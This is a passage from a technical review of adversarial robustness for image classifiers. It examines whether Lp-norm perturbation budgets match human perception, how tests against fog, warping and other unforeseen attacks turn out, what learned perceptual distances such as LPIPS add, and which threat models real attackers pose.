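Photographs are smoother than stripes, but moving one slightly still produces a perturbation with a large norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from earlier work, small colour pictures of a dog and a horse that networks misclassified after a slight shift and rotation. The altered pictures were at least 15.83 from the originals in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞, roughly 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

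Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the opposite error by replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, was imperceptible. A model that ignores every change of length 19 will therefore miss the pineapple, and the same problem arises for any collection of pictures with small objects. The underlying reason, which Borji (2022) points to in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, is that a norm treats all pixels alike, while people depend much more on some pixels, such as those along edges, than on others.

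In the slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared a digit with a noisy copy of itself and with digits of other classes. Two different digits could be closer in ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2 than the digit and its noisy copy. The closest pair in ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, which were 19.9 apart, but their ℓ∞ distance was 0.996, almost the maximum. This supports his preference for ℓ∞ on such data, though he noted that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

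### When people notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm predicts when people notice a change. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms. Half of those did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no justification.

The experiment included the 42 of 68 online recruits who passed all the attention checks. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. Of the ten kinds of perturbation for each photograph, two came from standard attacks and eight changed chosen sets of colour values by equal amounts.

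If people judged changes by a norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would have the same norm. Suppose a perturbation changes s colour values by a steps each. For every p above zero, its size is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

If an Lp norm predicts when people notice a perturbation, two perturbations that change the same number of values should become noticeable at the same strength a, whatever p is. In the cat image, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 brightness steps, but 37 steps were enough when the same number of red values lay around the cat's eyes, a difference that no choice of p can explain.

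In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 steps, but they noticed a change to the whole photograph only at a median of 9.5. This happened even though, at equal strength, the change to the whole photograph contains the change to the square and is at least as large in every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

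None of the alternatives they tried matched human perception either. These were the earth mover's distance (the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of brightness values into the other's), structural similarity (SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern), and distances between a neural network's internal features. On the macaw, the median feature distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for one standard attack. An attack is designed to disturb the network, so it moves the features a long way before people see anything. Some later defences nevertheless rely on a learned perceptual distance. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, varied least, but still considerably.

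Three photographs are a small sample, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that some norm always works. Participants could also look back at the original at any time, so their thresholds may be lower than those of someone who sees only the altered picture.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked a more practical question, namely how well different measures rank adversarial images by visible damage. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet pictures, which gave 360 images. In a controlled viewing room, 18 observers saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then compared the average ratings with the three usual norms and with fifteen measures of image fidelity. A rank correlation of 1 would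 mean that a measure put the images in exactly the observers' order:

| Measure | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion, the best of the fifteen | 0.973 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that most of the fifteen measures do better. Their rank correlations do not support this for ℓ2, because only one of the fifteen scored higher. When they fitted a curve and then measured linear correlation, ℓ2 scored 0.914 and the peak signal-to-noise ratio scored 0.962. But for pictures of equal size that ratio is a rescaled ℓ2 distance, so the difference comes from how well the fitted curve suited each scale. The norm that clearly failed was ℓ∞, which RobustBench uses for its best-known ranking.

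The good result for ℓ2 comes from a narrow set of images. All 360 came from gradient-based attacks, and the damage ranged from invisible to severe, which makes ranking easier. None of the images had been shifted or rotated, and Sen and colleagues had deliberately varied where the changes fell. A measure can rank perturbations well within one family and still fail across families. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) found that different people tend to pick the same altered images as closest to an original, and that their picks can differ from a ranking by ℓ1.

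People can often see perturbations at the standard budget. In a detection test in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified altered images most of the time at budgets of 4/255 and above, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. The paper suggests that such changes may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks.

But a visible change need not make a picture hard to read. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled ImageNet pictures overlaid with plainly visible geometric masks that fool models. They chose among ten distinct classes with no time limit, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. That is enough for a robustness test, because the original labels then still apply. (Whether real attackers need invisible changes is a separate matter.)

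### When people see a different object

Sharif and colleagues tested readability directly, with 399 participants in three online studies, one for each of three norms. Each participant chose labels for 25 pictures from a list of ten. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. For the ℓ0 study, a member of the team edited digits by hand. For the other two, an attack program pushed the pictures towards high structural similarity for the second group and low similarity for the third. People's average accuracy was:

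| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels on average, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 = 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The second and third groups saw changes with about the same norm but interpreted them very differently. People misread the hand-edited digits and were confident in their answers, averaging 4.19 out of 5.

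The CIFAR-10 changes were much larger than today's standard budgets. An ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and 0.1 in ℓ∞ is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the ℓ2 figure because they found no published limit on what people overlook. They acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds, so their study leaves open whether 8/255 is small enough to prevent it.

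### The human ceiling on CIFAR-10

The best evidence on perturbations of 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team trained the model that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, using 500 million samples, nearly all of them synthetic images. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, meaning that it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it gets wrong even when they are unaltered.

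Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then labelled the unaltered versions. On the attacked versions, the people were right about 64% of the time on average and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time, though its result does not describe current models. The people's accuracy was 25% higher on the unaltered versions, but they still mislabelled more than a tenth of them, so some of the images were hard even without an attack.

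Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model. The researchers call these images deceptive because they seem to show an object of the wrong class; a horse, for example, may look like another animal. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed nothing clearly.

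From these judgments they estimated what people would score on the whole benchmark:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

Here 7,371 is the number of attacked images that the model labelled correctly, and 1,675 is the average number of the remaining images that a person labelled correctly. Without the 727 invalid images, the model's score rises to 7,371/9,273 = 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

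Both human figures assume that people would label all 7,371 other images correctly, but the judges never saw those images. If people mislabeled 200 of them, the first estimate would drop by two percentage points. The attacks were also designed to fool the model. People could do much worse against attacks designed for them, so Bartoldson and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. The only judges were three members of the research team, too few to represent human vision in general.

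The adjusted score of 79.49% probably overstates the model's robustness. The adjustment excludes an image if the one altered version that AutoAttack produced was invalid, but another perturbation within 8/255 might have fooled the model while leaving the picture readable, and the image should then count as a failure. Which altered images are invalid also depends on the model under attack, so correcting the scores of all 98 defended models on the leaderboard would require new human judgments for each. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images, but nobody has a reliable automatic test of validity.

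The estimate of 90.46% is close to a separate prediction in the same paper that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, however much computing anyone used. The team made this prediction after training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Even reaching the human level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The agreement is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond any trained model, and the estimate depends on the 7,371 images that nobody checked.

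Invalid images may become more common as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks misled people only when they had very little time to look, while images made to fool robust networks misled people more easily. This is probably because ordinary networks react to faint patterns that people ignore, so fooling a robust network requires features that people also use, such as the outline of a different animal. At a fixed perturbation limit, the benchmark's labels would then become least reliable for the best models.

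*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives some later support for the main finding, in a separate case with a different kind of model. It describes pictures, altered within 8/255, that seem to show a different class. The audience at a lecture in Lausanne saw some of them with a short list of possible labels and agreed with the attack's target label. This was an informal demonstration, and the short list may have helped.

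Risse and colleagues' measurements of the distances between photographs had suggested a much looser limit, about 34/255, but a picture that people misread does not have to resemble any photograph in the dataset. The human results also weaken the guarantee that Mangal and colleagues derived from certified accuracy, because that guarantee holds only if the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget.

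### When the class changes and the model's answer does not

A benchmark that keeps the original labels can make two mistakes once a perturbation changes what people see:

| What people see | The model keeps the original label | The model changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | Scored as correct, and it is | Scored as an error, and it is |
| A different class | Scored as correct, but it is an error | Scored as an error, but it may be correct |

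The bottom-left cell contains images whose true class the attacker changed without changing the model's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call these invariance-based adversarial examples in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues examined only images on which the model's answer differed from the original label, so nobody knows how many of the model's 7,371 apparent successes on CIFAR-10 belong in that cell.

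In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label resists all ordinary adversarial examples but misses every change of class. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more useful digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the picture. The rounding makes it very robust in ℓ∞ but also removes grey strokes just below the threshold, which people can see plainly. A picture that people read as a 4 can therefore become identical to a 1 before it reaches the network.

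Even a nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses. Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier that separates two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions but ignores ten of the dimensions. It scored almost 100% on test data. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one through the ignored dimensions without changing the classifier's answer. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere until so much of its length lies in the ignored dimensions that the classifier labels it as inner. Ordinary attacks would find only the second failure.

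Training for a larger budget can make a model more prone to the first kind of failure. For an input x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\,\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ shows a different class}\,\}$$

Suppose that a change of length 4 turns a picture of a 3 into a 5, while a slightly shifted copy of the same 3 lies at a distance of 9. A model that is robust up to a distance of 3 may still misclassify the shifted copy, but one that is robust up to a distance of 9 must classify the 5 as a 3. No robustness radius prevents both errors, because the 5 is closer to the original under the norm than the shifted copy is.

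A better distance would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. Under a perfect distance, every picture would be closer to all the pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, so a program could label new pictures perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. Their program took a digit, found the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the first towards the second. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for each norm. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. In ℓ0, the program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with a median of 25 changed pixels.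 In ℓ∞, it succeeded on 21 of 100 at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4, while the hand edits succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4.

They then compared models with people on the digits that had changed class. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained against perturbations of that size never agreed with them. This sample was small because few of the attacks had succeeded. At 0.4, a defence with a published robust accuracy of 60% agreed with people on only 8% of the altered digits.

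Another model had a certificate for 87% of the test digits at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 of the program's examples at that budget, including those that did not change people's answers, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten labels, because the label its certificate validly guaranteed was wrong for these digits.

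When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people on the altered digits less often as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Adversarial training gives little protection against perturbations larger than the training budget and can even do harm, since a network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to digits altered by 0.3 or more.

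The ordinary test set doesn't reveal this, because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. A model can score well using clues that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains predictive after changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but at large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

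All of this evidence comes from images of digits and from perturbation limits about ten times as large as 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large perturbations. They expect the same trade-off to appear on photographs once models are robust enough. As early signs, they cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. They also cite defences trained on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of 32/255. Other researchers had already used changes of that size to blend one class into another.

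### Whether robust models classify pictures as people do

A model could resist every change within its perturbation budget and still place the boundary between two kinds of object differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet classifiers trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust models would confidently give it different labels, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

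Each of the four models used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The average across the four models had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two disagreeing models had predicted it. But a model that classified as people do would have scored far above the others, and none did.

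A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen because robust models disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

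## Tests of norm-trained models against other kinds of change

A real attacker may rotate a picture or stick a label on it, which usually makes a large perturbation in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm does not imply robustness to such attacks. But they think a model that fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

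### What a failure within a norm implies

The reverse inference is a point about sets. Let S be the altered inputs within a perturbation budget and T the altered inputs that a real attacker can produce. Write RA_S and RA_T for the model's robust accuracy against the changes in S and in T. If the real attacker can produce everything in S, then every input in S that fools the model is also available to that attacker:

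$$S\subseteq T\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{RA}_T\le \mathrm{RA}_S$$

Suppose a model still classifies 40 of 100 images correctly under every pixel change up to 8/255. An attacker who can make those changes and also rotate the images will fool it on at least 60 of them. The attacker may also fool it on some of the other 40, so passing a norm-bounded test proves much less than failing one. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

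The inference fails when S contains inputs that the attacker cannot produce. An attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign cannot brighten one pixel of the camera's image by 8 steps and darken the next. The model's score of 40% sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its accuracy against that attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that most research assumes the attacker can edit the model's input directly, which is often unrealistic for malware and for language.

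### Warping, recolouring and compression

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained copies of one network against a single kind of change each and tested every copy against five kinds. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, the attacks were warping (moving pixels slightly), recolouring, and changes to the numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues set the strengths so that people noticed all five about equally often. The accuracies were:

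| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

The last column gives the share of images that each model classified correctly under every attack. The ℓ∞ model classified more than half the images correctly under the attack it was trained against, but only one in 200 under all five. The ℓ2 model did somewhat worse than the ℓ∞ model against recolouring but much better against JPEG changes and warping. It even did better against JPEG changes than against the ℓ2 perturbations it was trained against.

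The warping model is a clear exception to the reverse inference. It fails almost completely within both norms, yet an attacker who could only warp pictures would fail on 65% of the images. It also shows that narrowness is not peculiar to norms. Training against any single kind of change seems to protect mainly against that kind and its close relatives. (Even among norms, as *Adversarial Frontiers* showed, a different CIFAR-10 defence ranks first in each.)

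On CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations, 54.5% against recolouring and 4.8% against warping. Someone who tested only recolouring would have concluded that robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations carries over very well to other kinds of change.

### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

A defender rarely knows which changes an attacker will make next. Advertisers, for instance, alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on earlier ads. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore tested 48 adversarially trained models on attacks that most of the models had not been trained against. The attacks include simulated fog, simulated snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of striped patches. Random snow or fog hardly affects a classifier, but light snow in which the attacker chooses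 the brightness of each flake does more damage than heavy random snow.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between attacks, because some attacks are stronger. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model M with models trained for the attack in question:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy against attack A at strength ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy that training against A achieved at that strength. If a model averages 30% over the six strengths and the specialists average 60%, it scores 50. The table gives the score for ℓ∞ and the average score for six other attacks, which are fog, snow, Gabor noise, warping, JPEG changes and ℓ1:

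| Training | Unaltered accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average of six other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ tests are misleading because the ℓ∞ score keeps rising after the average score on the other attacks has begun to fall. This happens between 8/255 and 16/255, but few benchmarks use budgets that large. Up to 8/255, norm training tripled the average on the other attacks, so the table is also decent evidence that moderate norm training helps against changes outside the norm. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computing as ℓ2 training alone and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

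In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a rewritten version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and more recent models. Their headline score is a model's average accuracy over eight of the attacks on full ImageNet:

| Model and training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | Average over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
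| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Within one architecture, norm training helps, raising ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%. Across architectures, the norm score is a poor predictor of performance on the eight attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255, but it does nearly twice as well on these attacks as the ResNet-50 trained for ℓ∞. The best model, DINOv2, had no adversarial training and owes its score to pretraining on a very large scale. Because these models differ in size, training data and defence, we cannot tell from the table how much each factor contributed.

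Norm training may help least against changes that cover part of the image. Kaleidoscope, one of the eight attacks, lays coloured polygons over the image. The norm-trained ConvNeXt kept 2.5% accuracy against it and the norm-trained ViT 8.1%, while DINOv2 kept 46.2%. Of the eight attacks, Kaleidoscope is the closest to an adversarial patch, a printed sticker that makes a model misclassify whatever it is attached to. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image. If it turns black pixels white, it has the maximum ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 length of about 87, so training at 8/255 includes no changes this large.

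Kaufmann and colleagues still use norms, but apply them to the settings of each attack. An attack turns a list of hidden settings δ, such as the brightness of the snowflakes, into an altered image A(x, δ), and limits the norm of δ. Researchers treat rotation similarly. Mangal and colleagues point out that no ℓp ball contains exactly the rotated versions of an image, but that the angle can still be bounded. For every attack, researchers must still decide how large the setting can be before the picture no longer shows its class. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this with human judges for the attack strengths used in their main score.

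*RAMP* (2024) tested CIFAR-10 models against six attacks from outside their training, including fog, snow and warping. Models trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ had almost the same average accuracy (46.9%, 47.5% and 46.2%), and the ℓ∞ model classified the most images correctly under all six attacks (19.1%, against 16.2% for ℓ2). The advantage of ℓ2 training in the ImageNet experiments is therefore not universal. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) found that norm training made one ResNet-50 more vulnerable to other attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection. The researchers had planted backdoors in that network's training data for another experiment, so it may not be typical.

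### Large changes of colour and texture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents two attacks with no limit on the norm of the change. One recolours a photograph using a network that colours black-and-white pictures. The other adds texture from a picture of the attacker's target class. In one example, an unrestrained form of the colour attack turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish.

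In a test of whether the altered images looked natural, 598 online workers viewed altered images beside their originals, each pair for three seconds, and chose which image was realistic. If people cannot tell the difference, they choose the altered image half the time.

| Images | Average ℓ∞ | Average ℓ2 (scaled) | Altered image chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard norm attack | 0.05 | 0.030 | 50% |
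| The same attack with a larger budget | 0.35 | 0.119 | 33% |
| Changed texture | 0.20 | 0.041 | 43% |
| Changed colours | 0.45 | 0.071 | 47% |

The recoloured images had nearly nine times the ℓ∞ size of the standard attack's images and looked almost as natural. People noticed when the standard attack was enlarged. Bhattad and colleagues present this as evidence that norms in general are poor measures of how natural an image looks, but their own averages support that claim more strongly for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2. Across the 11 sets of images, the ranking by ℓ2 size has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ranking, compared with about 0.2 for ℓ∞. Fezza and colleagues' ratings showed the same contrast between the two norms.

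Bhattad and colleagues also took the images they had made to fool a ResNet-50 and tested them on two versions of a larger network, one with adversarial training and one without. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one texture attack from 10.9% to 2.1%, but that of the comparable colour attack only from 14.1% to 12.5%. Because these are transfer attacks, the low rates for both versions are weak evidence of how either would fare against an attacker who targeted it directly.

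### A distance measured by a neural network

If pixel norms disagree with people about warping and colour, researchers can look for a better distance. The most widely used candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how two pictures affect an image classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the same network and record the output of every layer. At each position in a layer, this is a short list of numbers, one for each feature that the layer detects.
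2. Rescale each of these lists to an ℓ2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list, φ(x), and take the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures' lists:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

If a layer has one position and two features, and the first picture produces (3, 4) and the second (4, 3), rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. If the second picture had produced (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because rescaling keeps only the ratio between the features. LPIPS is thus still a norm, taken of the difference between rescaled features. The original version also weights the features to fit human judgments, a step that Laidlaw and colleagues leave out.

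The researchers tested whether LPIPS distance matches people's judgments of when two images differ. Online workers saw two pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and answered whether they were the same. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time. For each type and strength of attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an older image classifier, and even an untrained network gave a higher correlation than ℓ2 distance between pixels.

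This seems to contradict Sen and colleagues, who found that feature distances were poor predictors of when people notice a change. But Sen and colleagues looked at individual photographs, and a correlation between averages hides disagreement about single images. Laidlaw and colleagues also made their norm, warping and colour attacks against other networks, so those attacks were not designed to disturb AlexNet's features.

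Perceptual adversarial training uses LPIPS instead of a norm to define which altered images a model is trained to resist. On ImageNet-100, the resulting model correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the ℓ2 model, although it had trained on none of those attacks. Most of the gain came from warping, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 51.3%. Average accuracy across the five attacks rose more modestly, from 39.5% to 46.4%. The paper gives the ℓ2 model's average on unfamiliar attacks as 31.5%, apparently because it divides the sum of four accuracies by five. Kaufmann and colleagues later found a similarly modest gain on their eight attacks, from 22.6% for the best norm-trained model to 26.2% for the perceptual model.

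Using a neural network to measure distance introduces a new weakness. An attacker may find a change that people see plainly but that barely affects the network's measurement, so the image counts as close to the original. Mangal and colleagues rejected such distances for certificates for this reason. In one version of perceptual training, the model being trained also computes the distance, so the measure changes as the model learns.

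Laidlaw and colleagues' training also did not make models robust to changes that are small in LPIPS, the distance it used. Their strongest attack, which searches directly for images that are close in LPIPS, reduced their best ImageNet-100 model to 2.4% accuracy. A fixed pixel norm describes human vision less well than LPIPS does, but an attacker cannot manipulate it.

### Noise, blur and bad weather

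Most damaged images are not the work of an attacker, so RobustBench also ranks models by their average accuracy on common corruptions, such as noise and blur, across several types and severities. An adversarial attack instead searches for the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on common corruptions correlated with accuracy under random versions of their attacks. When they optimised the attacks, the pattern of results across models looked more like that for norm attacks.

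Croce and colleagues found that the norm-trained CIFAR-10 models, especially those trained for ℓ2, tended to do significantly better than an ordinary model on corrupted images. Models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on a newly collected test set and on pictures from another source. Robustness may not explain all of this, because these models were often more accurate on unaltered images too. The ℓ∞ models were worse than ordinary ones at recognising that an input belonged to none of their classes.

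A model can be robust to corruptions but much less robust to adversarial attacks. In *RAMP*'s tests, a model built for corruptions correctly classified 91.1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73.4% to 78.2% for the models trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But it classified no image correctly under all six unfamiliar attacks. Its accuracy fell to zero against JPEG changes, and it lost most of its accuracy to warping. It kept about 75% accuracy against adversarial fog and Gabor noise, so *RAMP* goes too far in describing it as having no adversarial robustness.

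### How well a norm score predicts the rest

Kaufmann and colleagues describe norm robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks as correlated but distinct. Across the ten models in their main table, the correlation between ℓ∞ accuracy and average accuracy over the eight attacks is about 0.4. This figure is only a rough indication, because they chose the models partly for their good results. It is consistent with the other evidence that norm training usually makes a given network somewhat more robust to other changes, but that a ranking by norm robustness can be badly wrong about robustness to those changes.

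*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets with results on many other vision benchmarks and found that the correlations varied widely. At the two larger budgets, many of the correlations were negative for benchmarks that compare a model's behaviour with people's. Some correlations also changed considerably with the budget. The benchmarks with strong positive correlations mostly measured how far a model relies on texture. A single correlation between robustness and results on all the other benchmarks would therefore mean little.

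There is less evidence on current architectures. Many vision models are now transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, while older convolutional networks slide small filters across it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that transformers lose much of their accuracy when an attacker alters the phase of an image's frequencies, which is roughly the position of its light and dark bands. People may not notice these changes, and convolutional networks stay fairly stable under them. On Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, the norm-trained transformer did slightly better than the norm-trained convolutional network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little work on how transformers handle common corruptions.

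According to *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), researchers have little theoretical understanding of which other attacks a model will resist if it resists a particular one. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites advice to test corruptions, spatial changes, adversarial perturbations and reliance on texture separately.

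## Studies of real attackers and deployed systems

A model's robustness within a norm is a poor guide to its robustness against other kinds of change, so the value of a norm-based test depends partly on which changes attackers make in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for products and services that someone has a reason to attack, and asked what the attacker would be free to submit. They distinguish five levels of constraint:

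| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Getting a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
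| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the necessary content | Sending spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate who streams a boxing match has to start from the original broadcast, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed. They will accept a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen as long as they can follow the fight, and pirates already use such tricks. Cropping, like shifting an image slightly, usually produces a perturbation with a large norm.

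Other attackers may have no original input from which to measure a perturbation. Lowd and Meek analyze a spammer who has one ideal message and loses something with every edit, but a spammer who will accept any working advertisement can write a new one instead.

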